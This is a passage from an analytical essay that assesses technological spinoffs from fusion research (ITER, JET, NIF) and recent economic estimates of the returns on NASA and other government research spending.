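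Even those 7 cents don't measure new technology. The consultants gave the model the amounts spent in each country and industry, so it could not distinguish an improved magnet from an ordinary building. Buildings, infrastructure and power supplies made up 53% of the agency's contracts. A small difference in favor of ITER could mean only that its money went to countries and industries where spending has a larger effect in the model.

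CSIL also surveyed 266 suppliers, and 61 replied. Of those, 77% reported better technical know-how and about half reported improved products or processes, though companies that had gained from the work may have been more willing to reply. When it compared suppliers' financial accounts with those of similar firms, CSIL found a positive effect on employment but no significant effect on sales or assets within two years.

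Two years is short compared with the roughly five that NASA's contractors needed to bring an invention to market, so larger effects may come later. But the patent record is also thin, with only 33 groups of related patents since 2008. Fusion for Energy has spent more than €7 billion since 2007, or over €200 million per group.

The agency's rules explain part of this. ITER's members share the rights to what its contractors invent, and many contractors told CSIL that they found the terms restrictive. Fusion for Energy also has one technology transfer officer, while CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has 25. ITER might produce more spinoffs with better rules and more staff, but the present figures do not show that it is a major source of them.

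### Superconducting wire and tape

Superconductors are the most commonly cited fusion spinoff. A superconductor carries current without resistance when it is cold enough, so it can power a strong magnet without wasting energy as heat. Hospital scanners, particle accelerators and large tokamaks all use superconducting magnets, so it is easy to assume that fusion research contributed to the scanners.

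Most hospital scanners would have had their superconducting wire without fusion research, because manufacturers learned to mass-produce it for particle accelerators. Researchers identified niobium-titanium as a useful magnet material in the early 1960s. In the 1970s Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, needed wire for about a thousand magnets in its Tevatron accelerator. By filling its orders, manufacturers learned to make niobium-titanium wire in large quantities and to a consistent quality, just before scanner makers needed it. Fusion researchers built some superconducting magnets in the same period, but JET, the largest European fusion machine, used copper coils.

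Fusion had a larger effect on niobium-tin, a brittle material that works in stronger fields. ITER needed about 500 tonnes of it for its main coils, and manufacturers raised world output from about 15 tonnes a year to around 100 to meet the order. ITER was a large early customer, but it did not create a lasting market of the same size. Most of ITER's orders were complete by 2015. The upgrade of CERN's Large Hadron Collider also uses niobium-tin, but it needed only tens of tonnes, and much of that wire came from a separate American program for accelerator magnets. Ordinary hospital scanners still use niobium-titanium. Manufacturers negotiate large orders for niobium-tin privately, so its price is hard to track, but a single burst of demand was unlikely to lower it permanently.

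Two companies in Trinomics' *Study on the impact of the ITER project activities in the EU* (2024), which presents cases from the 2018 research, show how much ITER relied on existing industries. ASG Superconductors of Italy, which had built about a third of the Large Hadron Collider's main bending magnets under an earlier name, took part in contracts worth €183.5 million for ITER's magnets. Bruker received €22.8 million to supply niobium-tin wire between 2009 and 2014. Trinomics suggests that materials for ITER's magnets could have uses in medicine and the life sciences, but Bruker was already making niobium-tin magnets for laboratory instruments. ITER probably improved both companies' skills but did not create their businesses.

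The newest study, by Trinomics, describes its examples as "case studies of innovative companies". Like Mathematica's four NASA technologies, they are selected successes, so they cannot show how often suppliers benefit.

Newer superconducting tapes may become a better example. They use ceramic materials that physicists discovered in the 1980s, and they can produce very strong magnetic fields without such extreme cooling. Governments and companies first developed the tape mainly for power cables and other electrical equipment, and fusion companies adopted it later. In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems and MIT tested a magnet containing 267 kilometers of tape, and a tokamak needs thousands of kilometers. Manufacturers have expanded their factories to meet this demand and the price has fallen, though the tape still costs far more than niobium-titanium wire. If it becomes cheap enough for power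 grids, fusion will deserve part of the credit, but much of that share would belong to private investors, who paid for most of the recent orders.

### Robots for radioactive places

Fusion has a stronger claim to have advanced remote handling, the use of robots where people cannot safely work. Neutrons made the inside of JET radioactive, so its engineers developed long jointed arms to replace parts. American nuclear laboratories had already built mechanical arms for handling radioactive material in the 1940s, but JET's engineers had to do delicate work deep inside a cramped machine.

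Some of JET's remote-handling contractors founded Oxford Technologies, now part of Veolia, in 2000. Its first customers were mostly in fusion, and other nuclear businesses followed. In 2015 it began work on the damaged reactors at Fukushima, for which it adapted its technology into a robotic boom that can reach almost 22 meters through an opening 60 centimeters wide.

The boom was not ready when the plant's owner removed its first sample of the melted fuel in November 2024, so the owner used a simpler telescopic device. Herr and colleagues' claim that the boom "proved essential" for reaching the fuel was therefore premature. The company is still a true spinoff, since it took skills from fusion to other work. But Japan had strong reasons to pay for suitable robots anyway, so JET's contribution was probably to save some development time.

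Other examples in the British study have weaker links to fusion. OC Robotics made snake-like robotic arms for aircraft factories and other confined spaces. The study calls it a spinout mainly because its founder began his career at Culham. Oxbotica, which makes software for driverless vehicles, came out of Oxford University and tests its vehicles on the Culham site. Tokamak Energy did grow out of Culham, but it is trying to build fusion reactors, which is the program's own goal. The study also mentions that more than 20 businesses, including one offering weight-loss services, rent space at Culham.

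The robots have given UKAEA a second line of work. In 2014 it announced a robotics center, which had grown to about 160 engineers by 2020 and works on driverless vehicles as well as reactors. The center brings in some commercial work, but many of its partners' contracts are for ITER. Similarly, Trinomics presents the Finnish research institute VTT as an example of ITER's benefits, but the main contract, worth €70 million to a consortium, is for designing robots to maintain ITER.

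Most of the benefits of Culham's training programs also stay within fusion. Almost all of the more than 70 apprentices Culham had trained by 2020 went on to work there, which helps the laboratory but does not spread their skills to other industries.

### Microwaves, materials and plasma processing

Tokamaks use powerful microwaves to heat their plasma. These usually come from a gyrotron, in which electrons spiral through a magnetic field and give up some of their energy as microwaves. Soviet researchers invented the gyrotron in the 1960s, and fusion laboratories then paid for most of the work that raised its steady output to about a megawatt. Less powerful gyrotrons now strengthen the signals in some laboratory instruments for studying molecules.

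Quaise Energy, an American company, wants to use gyrotrons to drill for geothermal heat by melting and vaporizing rock. The idea came from Paul Woskov, a fusion researcher at MIT, so the company is a spinoff by any definition. It has drilled test holes but has not yet produced energy. The market for instruments is small, so the value of gyrotrons outside fusion depends mostly on whether this kind of drilling works.

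The evidence for spinoffs in heat-resistant materials consists largely of plans. UKAEA's *Fusion Futures Industry Capability Impact Report* describes a program that committed £14.9 million to industry in the year to March 2026. One contractor, Severn Thermal Solutions, developed equipment for testing materials at extreme temperatures in a vacuum, which could also interest aerospace companies. Another project found promising ways to join a steel that resists heat and radiation. UKAEA selected both as success stories but reports no sales outside fusion for either. However, it lets companies keep the rights to their designs, which gives them a better chance of finding outside customers than ITER's rules do. Fusion has also borrowed from the aerospace industry, which developed the type of material used in the carbon-fiber tiles that protected JET's walls for years.

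Plasma processing could be worth much more, because chipmakers use plasmas to etch the patterns on nearly every modern chip. Researchers at the University of York explain in a case study for Herr and colleagues that the negative ions they study are important in fusion heating systems, chipmaking and spacecraft engines. Fusion and industrial plasma processing do share physics, and some fusion researchers, such as Francis Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles, later worked on plasmas for industry.

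But the chip industry did not need fusion research to get started. Its engineers were using plasmas to strip and etch materials by the early 1970s, at temperatures far below those in a tokamak. Fusion research probably helped later by training people and improving ways to measure plasmas. As with Apollo's purchases of chips, speeding up the chip industry by even a few weeks could be worth more than all of fusion's robots and gyrotrons, but neither the British nor the European study estimates how much time fusion saved.

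## Laser fusion research, 1960s to 2026

The American government has funded laser fusion mainly to help maintain its nuclear weapons, whereas magnetic fusion's sponsors want electricity. Whether the laser program has missed its goal therefore depends on which of these goals is meant. Its supporters credit it with a Nobel-winning way of making intense laser pulses, the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a treatment that keeps metal parts from cracking.

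### How lasers compress a fuel pellet

Laser fusion squeezes a speck of deuterium and tritium so hard that some of it fuses in less than a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart. Physicists call this inertial confinement because only the fuel's own inertia holds it together. A tokamak, by contrast, holds a thin plasma for seconds or minutes.

At the National Ignition Facility (NIF), part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, 192 laser beams enter a small gold cylinder and heat its walls until they give off x-rays. The x-rays strike a capsule about two millimeters wide, lined with frozen fuel. The capsule's surface blows off and drives the rest inward. Campbell (2025), in *High Energy Lasers*, compares the target to an imploding rocket and says it reaches about 200 miles per second and compresses the fuel to more than 100 billion atmospheres. The center of the fuel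 ignites first, and the helium nuclei it produces heat the fuel around it. A tiny flaw in the capsule can ruin the shot by letting capsule material mix into the fuel and cool it.

John Nuckolls, who worked out the idea of laser fusion at Livermore in the 1960s, predicted that ignition would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. It took two million, as Livermore's director, Kim Budil, recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). Nuckolls had only a one-dimensional model. It treated the capsule as a perfect sphere, so it left out the lopsidedness and mixing that later caused most of the problems.

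### A weapons program that also promised electricity

The United States stopped testing nuclear explosives in 1992. According to GAO's *Improvements Needed for Managing Recapitalization of Fusion Facilities* (2025), the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, relies on NIF and two smaller facilities to create conditions like those inside an exploding weapon. Tri-Valley CAREs' *FY26 LLNL Laboratory Table* (2025) lists Livermore's inertial fusion work among the weapons items, with a request of about $472 million for fiscal year 2026.

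In the mid-1990s NIF's planners expected to finish building it in the early 2000s, but it opened in 2009. The campaign to reach ignition, defined here as getting more fusion energy from the target than the laser delivers to it, had a deadline of September 30, 2012. By then the best shots had produced only a few thousand joules. NIF first succeeded on December 5, 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) reports the best result since then, 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light on April 7, 2025. The laboratory still listed this as the record in March 2026.

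As a weapons program, NIF reached its main technical goal ten years late. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that NIF has since used an ignition shot to help certify that a new warhead, the W87-1, can survive harsh conditions. Damage to NIF's optics has temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules, but an upgrade planned for 2032 should raise fusion yields above 30 megajoules. The weapons program's need for ignition is less clear. Livermore and the other weapons laboratories had assessed the stockpile every year since the 1990s without ignition, although they used data from NIF's many other experiments.

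Livermore also promised electricity. Its brochure *LIFE*, named after a proposed power plant, called laser fusion "a practical, near-term approach". Livermore dropped the proposal after NIF missed the 2012 deadline.

### Why target gain is not net electricity

Target gain, the ratio of fusion energy to laser energy, was 4.13 in the record shot. This ratio doesn't count the electricity needed to fire the laser. GAO estimates that electricity at about a hundred times the energy the laser delivers. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) gives a figure of more than 300 to 400 megajoules for the first ignition shot. The table applies both estimates to the record shot.

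| Stage | Energy in megajoules |
|---|---|
| Electricity to fire the laser | Roughly 200 to 400 |
| Laser light delivered to the target | 2.08 |
| Fusion energy released | 8.6 |
| Electricity a plant could make from it, at 35% efficiency | 3.0 |

A power plant based on this shot would get back about 1% of the electricity it used. To break even, a plant has to satisfy this condition:

laser efficiency × target gain × efficiency of turning heat into electricity > 1

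*How Inertial Fusion Energy Works*, a Livermore explainer, calls for a laser that is more than 10% efficient. If the laser is 10% efficient and the plant converts 35% of its heat to electricity, the gain has to be about 29 just to keep the laser running. For the laser to use only a quarter of the plant's output, the gain has to be about 114.

The laser would also have to fire 10 to 20 times a second. NIF averaged 337 shots a year from 2020 to 2024, and a plant firing ten times a second would match that in 34 seconds. With a 2-megajoule laser and a gain of 100, each shot would yield about 19 kilowatt-hours, worth around a dollar at wholesale prices. Each target would have to cost much less than that, but NIF's targets cost thousands of dollars each.

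### Chirped pulse amplification

Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou invented chirped pulse amplification in the 1980s at the University of Rochester's Laboratory for Laser Energetics, whose main purpose is laser fusion. When they shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory published an announcement headlined "Fusion Research Leads to 2018 Nobel Prize".

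Researchers were trying to make laser pulses more powerful without destroying the laser. Very intense light travels more slowly through glass than dim light. Because a beam is brightest at its center, the center lags behind the edges and the beam starts to focus itself. This makes it more intense, so it focuses even faster, until it burns a hole in the glass. The damage depends on power, which is energy divided by time, so the same energy can pass through safely if it arrives over a longer time.

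*Generating High-Intensity Ultrashort Optical Pulses* (Strickland, 2018) describes how the first system worked. Strickland sent a weak infrared pulse through 1.4 kilometers of optical fiber, which widened its range of wavelengths. Longer wavelengths travel faster in the fiber, so they moved to the front, and the pulse stretched to 300 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A glass amplifier then raised its energy almost a million times, to 2 millijoules. Finally, a pair of gratings sent the longer wavelengths along a longer path, so the shorter ones caught up and the pulse shrank to 2 picoseconds.

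A 2-millijoule pulse lasting 2 picoseconds has a power of a billion watts. In the amplifier, the same energy was spread over 300 picoseconds, so the glass had to withstand only about 7 million watts. Later systems stretch the pulse by a factor of thousands.

Such short pulses can tear material apart before heat spreads to its surroundings. They can also cut inside a transparent material, because the light is intense enough to do damage only at its focus. Manufacturers use them to cut phone cover glass. Eye surgeons use them to cut a flap in the cornea before reshaping it, and for some cataract and transplant operations. *Extreme Light Physics and Application* (Mourou, 2018) puts the number of eye patients at a million a year.

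The Laboratory for Laser Energetics' *LLE's Nobel-Winning Innovation that Revolutionized Laser Science* claims more than this. It lists magnetic resonance imaging among the beneficiaries, but MRI scanners use magnets and radio waves, not lasers. It also describes proton therapy as if hospitals produced the protons with lasers, but hospitals use conventional accelerators, such as the one at Loma Linda that SDI's managers advertised.

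The invention owed little to the goal of fusion. Strickland needed an intense laser for her thesis on how atoms combine many photons into one of higher energy. The starting pulse was unused infrared light from another experiment in Mourou's group, and the glassmaker Corning donated the fiber. Radar engineers already stretched and compressed radar pulses. The grating compressor dated from 1969, and the improved stretcher that most systems now use came from a 1987 proposal for telecommunications. Rochester's fusion laser delivered about a thousand joules per pulse, half a million times as much as Strickland's first amplifier.

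A general laser laboratory could therefore have done the same work. Since other researchers were improving fiber compression quickly by 1984, one of them would probably have combined the techniques within a few years. Fusion funding helped create a laboratory with experts in both short pulses and glass amplifiers, but the government could have funded such a laboratory for its own sake.

Fusion had even less to do with the eye surgery. Mourou moved to the University of Michigan in 1988, and the university credits its own researchers with developing the bladeless procedure (University of Michigan, 2019). IntraLase, a company from the university, brought it to market. Surgeons could already cut the flap with a blade. If the laser's advantage over the blade is worth $200 to each of a million patients a year, having the laser three years sooner was worth about $545 million, discounted at 5% a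 year to when the benefits began. That is slightly more than Livermore's inertial fusion request for 2026.

Fusion laboratories contributed more to the most powerful lasers. Mourou explains that researchers could add a stretcher and compressor to an existing fusion laser at fairly low cost. A French team did this in the early 1990s and reached 20 trillion watts. Livermore then made gratings about a meter wide and used part of its Nova fusion laser to build the world's first petawatt (quadrillion-watt) laser. Few general laboratories could have afforded a suitable laser to modify. However, these machines mostly serve physicists, including fusion researchers, so much of their value is not a spinoff.

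### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. The smallest feature they can print in one exposure is roughly:

feature size = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the printing process. The best earlier machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometers (billionths of a meter) and an aperture of 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometers, and the standard models have an aperture of 0.33. With k at 0.3, the smallest feature shrinks from 43 nanometers to 12.

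Almost everything absorbs light at 13.5 nanometers, including air and glass lenses, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors coated with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary reflects only a little light, but the layers are spaced so that the reflections reinforce one another. Even a good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors. The designers needed nearly perfect mirrors and a very bright source.

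Livermore had experience with both problems because its fusion researchers used x-ray mirrors to study laser-heated plasmas. In 1988 two of its scientists, Andrew Hawryluk and Lynn Seppala, proposed a chip printer based on such mirrors. But Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT had already presented images made this way in 1986, using x-rays from a particle accelerator. Bell Laboratories was also working on the idea, which therefore did not depend on fusion research.

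The American laboratories did more to show that extreme ultraviolet lithography could work. When the government cut funding for the research in the mid-1990s, Intel organized a group of chip companies that committed about $250 million to continue it at the Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley national laboratories. The laboratories completed a full prototype in 2001.

| Part of the technology | Main contributors |
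|---|---|
| First images | NTT in Japan; Bell Laboratories in the United States |
| Layered mirror coatings | IBM, Stanford and Livermore; later a Dutch plasma physics institute and Zeiss in Germany |
| Measuring the mirrors to a fraction of a nanometer | Livermore and Berkeley; Zeiss for production |
| Prototype of 2001 | Sandia, Livermore and Berkeley |
| Production light source | Cymer in California, with lasers from Trumpf in Germany; parallel work in Japan |
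| Production machine | ASML in the Netherlands |

Chipmakers did not use EUV in large-scale production until 2019. The prototype fired a laser at xenon, which produced too little light for a factory. Production machines hit about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, flattening each with a weak laser pulse and then turning it into plasma with a strong one. Engineers in industry did most of this work. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, many times what the American companies paid the national laboratories.

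ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. In 2024 it had about €8 billion in revenue from them and made a total profit of €7.6 billion. American lithography companies were already weak when the national laboratories began this work. Officials did not want to hand the results to Nikon and Canon, the Japanese market leaders, but they let ASML join in 1999 in return for promises to do some of its research and manufacturing in the United States. ASML bought the remaining large American competitor, Silicon Valley Group, in 2001.

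Although the profits went abroad, much of the benefit stayed in the United States. ASML bought Cymer in 2013 and still makes its light sources in San Diego. American companies such as Apple and Nvidia design many of the chips that factories in Taiwan print with EUV. Intel led the consortium but did not start selling chips made with EUV until 2023, about four years after its Asian rivals. For a government that counts only benefits to its own citizens, a spinoff is worth less when a foreign firm captures the profit, but it still has value because customers usually gain too.

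Even a small contribution to EUV could be worth more than the other laser spinoffs combined. Suppose EUV is worth $20 billion a year more than the next best way of making chips, starting in 2019. At a 5% discount rate, having it one month sooner is worth about $1.6 billion in 2019, or about $550 million discounted to 1997, when the consortium began. The 1997 figure is twice what the companies committed to the laboratories.

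It is uncertain how much later EUV would have arrived without the laboratories. Japanese and European researchers would have continued working on it, but Intel might not have backed it so early without a team that could build a whole system, and chipmakers were considering several rival methods. The laboratories could plausibly have saved a year or more. The fusion program deserves only part of the credit, because the companies paid for much of the work and Berkeley's main contribution came from an accelerator built for general research.

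A general laser laboratory probably would not have done as well. The prototype required experts in x-ray mirrors, hot plasmas and precision engineering, and Livermore had all of them partly because weapons and fusion research needed them. The Dutch institute that later worked on mirror coatings was also mainly a fusion laboratory. But a well-funded center for x-ray optics could have assembled most of the same people without pursuing laser fusion.

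### Laser peening

Laser peening strengthens metal by sending shock waves into it. A technician covers the part with tape or paint and runs a thin film of water over the covering. A laser pulse lasting tens of nanoseconds turns the surface of the covering into plasma. The water confines the plasma, so the pressure rises to tens of thousands of atmospheres and sends a shock into the metal, which permanently stretches a layer about a millimeter deep. The surrounding metal resists the stretching and compresses the layer. Cracks grow when metal is pulled apart, so they start less easily in a compressed layer.

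In laser peening, as in a fusion implosion, plasma blowing off a surface drives a shock inward. Researchers at Battelle, an Ohio research organization, developed the technique in the 1970s, so it did not originate at Livermore. Their laser could fire only once every few minutes, which was too slow for most factories. General Electric began using a faster version in the late 1990s to protect fan blades in B-1B bomber engines.

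Livermore contributed a faster laser. Its engineers had learned to cool laser glass and correct the distortions that heat causes, and in the 1990s they built a laser that could fire powerful pulses about five times a second. At that rate, a part that needs 1,000 pulses takes less than four minutes, compared with 50 hours for a laser that fires every three minutes. Defense agencies had paid for much of the design for other purposes, including imaging distant objects. The Metal Improvement Company licensed the technology and by the early 2000s was treating fan blades for airliner engines. Boeing later used the process to shape wing panels for the 747-8.

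Other companies commercialized laser peening without Livermore's laser. A company founded by former Battelle researchers sold its own peening systems, and Toshiba used much weaker lasers to treat the inside of Japanese nuclear reactors from 1999. Fusion research probably made peening affordable for large aircraft parts a few years sooner, but any laboratory with a good program in high-power glass lasers could have done the same.

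## New estimates of the return on public research, 2023 to 2026

Researchers in the 1970s had too little data to tell whether NASA had made the economy more productive. Economists have recently tried again with better data and methods, and the two most thorough attempts seem to contradict each other. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2023) found that the space race made NASA's contractors bigger but no more productive. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) found that nondefense government research, much of it NASA's, has returned more than 100% a year. Both pairs have since revised their figures.

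### Comparing places that were ready for the space race

NASA wanted to reach the Moon quickly, so it hired firms that were already good at the relevant work. Those firms might have grown anyway. An economist who simply compared places with and without NASA contracts would credit the agency with growth it did not cause.

Kantor and Whalley dealt with this using declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space program. Soviet engineers chose technologies because a space mission needed them, not because American firms were strong in them. The economists searched American patents from before 1958, the year Congress created NASA, for the scientific terms in these reports. They scored each industry in each county by how closely its patents matched the reports, and treated those above the median as capable of space work. Their data cover 19 broad manufacturing industries in 86 urban counties from 1947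 to 1992.

Suppose electronics grew by 60% in the capable counties and by 30% elsewhere. Some of that 30-point gap may have nothing to do with NASA, because places with advanced patents may do well in general. The method therefore subtracts the same gap for industries that received little NASA money. If the chemical industry grew by 5 points more in the capable counties than elsewhere, NASA's effect on electronics would be 25 points. The method treats electronics and transportation equipment, which includes aircraft, as the space industries because they received 89% of NASA's manufacturing contracts. Before 1958, the capable counties had not been growing noticeably faster than the others, which makes the comparison more believable.

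In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that employment, capital and value added in the favored industries grew by about 35 to 50% relative to the comparison group. The benefits did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties. Productivity did not detectably rise even by 1992. Kantor attributes this to the space race combining existing ideas and speeding up their development, but adding little new knowledge.

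In the 2023 version, the estimated effect on productivity after 1972 was a fall of 2%, give or take about 6 points, so a gain of up to 4% is possible. The average county's space industry had value added of $113 million in 1958, so a 4% gain would be worth about $4.5 million a year. That would be a small local return on the tens of millions of dollars a year that NASA was spending in the favored places.

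Missile contracts could also explain the contractors' growth, since missiles and space rockets use much of the same technology. Kantor and Whalley added military spending, military patents and defense-funded scientists to their equations, and the results barely changed. They concede that patent counts understate military research.

### Why the multiplier fell from 1.6 to 0.3

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), published in the *American Economic Review*, estimates that NASA's contracts had a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3, or 30 cents of extra local output per dollar spent. The 2023 working paper had estimated 1.6, close to the 1.8 that similar studies had found for other government spending. The final version calls the program's economic effects "only modest", whereas the working paper's abstract had called them "meaningful". Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, compares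 the new estimate with a multiplier of 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general.

Neither the interview nor the university's summary explains the drop. The growth estimates hardly changed, so they are unlikely to be the reason. The 2023 coefficients correspond to growth of 42% in value added, 52% in employment and 36% in capital, nearly the same as the range Kantor gave in 2025. Most of the revision therefore probably comes from a change in how the two economists converted growth into dollars, and the 2023 conversion had two weaknesses.

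The working paper scaled up the contractors' extra value added to total sales before dividing by NASA's extra spending. For the space race years, its multiplier of 1.6 implies about $128 million of extra sales for $80 million of extra spending. Multipliers normally measure value added, which avoids counting the same steel twice, once when the steelmaker sells it and again as part of a rocket. American manufacturers' sales were a little over twice their value added at the time, so the multiplier would have been about 0.75 without the scaling.

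The $80 million is also uncertain. Many places received no NASA money, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the working paper used a similar function that is defined at zero. With this function, the estimated effect of going from no spending to some spending depends on whether the amounts are entered in dollars or in millions. The method also produced a slightly higher figure, $88 million, for the years after the space race, although NASA's total spending had fallen by more than half in real terms by the mid-1970s. If the true figure for the space race years were two and a half times as high, the multiplier would fall from 0.75 to 0.3. This could explain the new number, but Kantor and Whalley may have reached it differently.

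The working paper also reported a social return of 77% a year, but that estimate is no longer reliable. A much lower multiplier would reduce it sharply. The estimate also did not measure new knowledge, and it counted all the contractors' extra output as a benefit, even though the additional workers and machines behind that output could have produced something elsewhere.

### What a comparison between counties can miss

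Kantor and Whalley had spending data for NASA's 100 largest contractors, which received about 90% of its contract money. They left out universities and NASA's own research centers. Universities employed only 1.7% of the people working for NASA in 1965, compared with 90% at private contractors, so leaving them out excluded few workers. But the exclusion could matter a great deal if most spillovers came from research rather than from building spacecraft.

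A more serious limit is that the method detects only differences between places. The NASTRAN program, for example, was available to engineers anywhere in the country. If it made manufacturers equally more productive in every county, the comparison would show no effect. The two economists also compared whole industries nationally, and found that the space industries had become larger but not more productive. That comparison would also miss a benefit that reached all industries equally.

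Inventors in space industries also moved to the places with the most relevant skills, and only 10% of the 6,000 scientists, engineers and administrators at NASA's new center in Houston came from the area. Part of the local growth was therefore lost growth elsewhere. Kantor and Whalley estimate that the net effect on other places was close to zero, perhaps because those places also sold more to the growing ones.

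### Budget changes that had nothing to do with the economy

Fieldhouse and Mertens study the whole American business sector, so they can capture benefits that spread across the country. Isolating the effect of research is difficult, however, because the economy also affects research budgets. For instance, Congress gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH) extra money in the 2009 stimulus package. If productivity later recovered for other reasons, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the recovery to the research.

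The two economists collected the research budgets of five agencies for 1947 to 2019: NASA, the NIH, the National Science Foundation, and the Departments of Defense and Energy. They found 257 cases in which an agency's budget rose by at least 5% or fell by at least 2.5% in a year, after inflation. They read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find the reason for each change, and discarded 46 that were responses to recessions, inflation, energy shocks or short-run deficits. The changes they kept include those tied to the creation of NASA after Sputnik, President Nixon's war on cancer and the Human Genome Project.

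Budgets can also follow longer trends, as when Congress funds a field because it already looks promising. Some of the progress would then have come without the money. To reduce this problem, the equations account for earlier productivity, earlier research by government and business, and stock prices in high-tech, manufacturing and health companies, which should rise when investors expect a breakthrough. This helps, but it may not remove the whole effect.

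After an increase in nondefense research, productivity does not change significantly for several years, then rises slowly. The effect is clearest after 8 to 15 years. An increase that adds 1% to the government's stock of research knowledge, valued at what it cost, eventually makes business about 0.2% more productive. Some of this comes from new schools, roads and power systems, which state and local governments tend to build in the same period. Excluding their contribution, the effect is about 0.11%.

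A rough calculation shows how such a small percentage becomes a very high return. The government's research stock averaged 6.6% of GDP, so adding 1% to it costs 0.066% of GDP. If productivity rises by 0.11%, output rises by about the same percentage:

yearly return = 0.11 ÷ 0.066 ≈ 1.67, or 167%

The December 2025 revision of *The Returns to Government R&D* puts the return at 140 to 210%, depending on the method. An earlier version gave 150 to 300%.

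These figures can be compared with NASA's old slogans. If knowledge loses 15% of its usefulness each year, the discount rate is 5%, and benefits take ten years to arrive, a dollar of research is worth about $4.30 at a return of 140% and $6.40 at 210%. Midwest's 7 to 1 may therefore have been close for government research in general, although its method could not establish that. But the new estimates include the benefits of research that achieved its purpose, so they do not give the value of byproducts from a failed program.

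Studies using other methods also find that public research raises productivity. In *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, Dyèvre (2024) studied American companies over 70 years and found that a 1% fall in the spillovers they received from public research reduced their productivity growth by 0.03 to 0.08%. This makes it more likely that public research has a real effect, but does not confirm a return as high as 140%.

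### How both findings can be right

A multiplier of 0.3 and a return of 140% do not necessarily conflict, because the first measures effects in a contractor's own industry and county around the time of the spending, and the second measures effects across the whole country many years later. NASA's contracts could have raised productivity everywhere while doing little for Los Angeles County relative to other counties.

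Fieldhouse and Mertens find that a typical increase in nondefense budgets is followed by relatively large increases in basic research, and lasting ones in work at universities and inside government agencies. By contrast, NASA spent most of its money in the 1960s paying contractors to develop and build hardware. Economists generally expect development to have smaller spillovers than basic research, because the results of development are more specific to the product.

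The choice of agencies explains less than it seems to. NASA received most of the extra dollars in the nondefense increases, with the NIH second. If NASA received 60% of the money and its research returned nothing, the other 40% would have had to return almost 440% for the average return to be 175%. That is hard to believe, so either NASA's research had benefits that the county comparison missed or the estimate of 140 to 210% is too high.

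There is some evidence that American research also benefits other countries. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) applied the same budget method to productivity in 69 other countries from 1980 to 2019. They estimate that the worldwide return on nondefense research is about twice the return to the United States alone. The largest gains were in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. These countries probably benefited by importing better machines, medicines and software. A comparison of American counties would miss these benefits. Unlike Chase's equation, the result doesn't depend on the Apollo years, because the data start in 1980.

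The size of the effect is a reason for caution. An American budget increase equal to 1% of the federal research stock, or less than 0.1% of American GDP, appears to raise foreign productivity by about 1% after 12 years. Higher budgets tend to last for several years, so total spending exceeds the initial increase, but the effect still seems very large.

A study of Energy Department grants to small companies, cited by Kantor and Whalley, also provides evidence against the idea that NASA's spillovers were large but invisible locally. Just under half of the spillovers in that study were local. If NASA's contracts had large spillovers that followed the same pattern, some should have shown up in the county data. The most likely explanation is that building spacecraft produced fewer spillovers than most nondefense research, while NASA's scientific and technical work did better than its contracts.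 If so, 140% is too high a return to assume for a program that mainly builds hardware.

### Defense and wartime research

Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defense research produced lasting productivity gains within 15 years. Their estimates varied so much across versions of the equation that the result is inconclusive rather than evidence of no benefit. Military secrecy and a focus on product development could both limit spillovers, or the benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear.

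In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen compared industries across OECD countries and found clearer benefits from defense research, which led companies to spend more of their own money on research and raised productivity growth. They used a country's overall defense research budget to predict how much each of its industries would receive. If aerospace usually gets 40% of the money and the budget rises by $100 million, for example, they would predict $40 million more for aerospace. This prediction is less likely than the actual funding to reflect the industry's own prospects.

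The two results are compatible, because data from many industries and countries allow far more comparisons than one nation's history and so can reveal smaller effects. De Souza and colleagues also found that American defense research raised productivity abroad, but by less than nondefense research and for a shorter time. Defense research therefore probably has some spillovers, though secrecy can delay them, as it did with SDI's work on adaptive optics.

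In *America, Jump-started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that American research programs during the Second World War led to lasting growth in local clusters of technology firms and inventors. This is a more encouraging precedent than the space race, but some of the clusters' growth may have come at the expense of other places. The wartime programs also met many of their urgent goals, such as better radar, so they offer little evidence about what a failed program leaves behind.

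### Mazzucato's case for missions

The economist Mariana Mazzucato makes the best-known recent case for moonshots in *Mission Economy* (2021). In its strongest form, the argument rests on how moonshots work rather than on a list of products. A government chooses an ambitious public goal and pays many organizations to try different ways of reaching it. The shared goal helps them coordinate and motivates people to work harder. Companies invest their own money because they can see there will be a buyer. Because the problems cut across many industries, some solutions turn out to have uses nobody planned.

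*Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier* (Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato, 2026) reports statistical evidence that public research had strong and lasting effects on American economic activity between 1947 and 2018. However, economic activity can rise simply because the government spends more, so this is weaker evidence of useful new knowledge than a rise in productivity would be.

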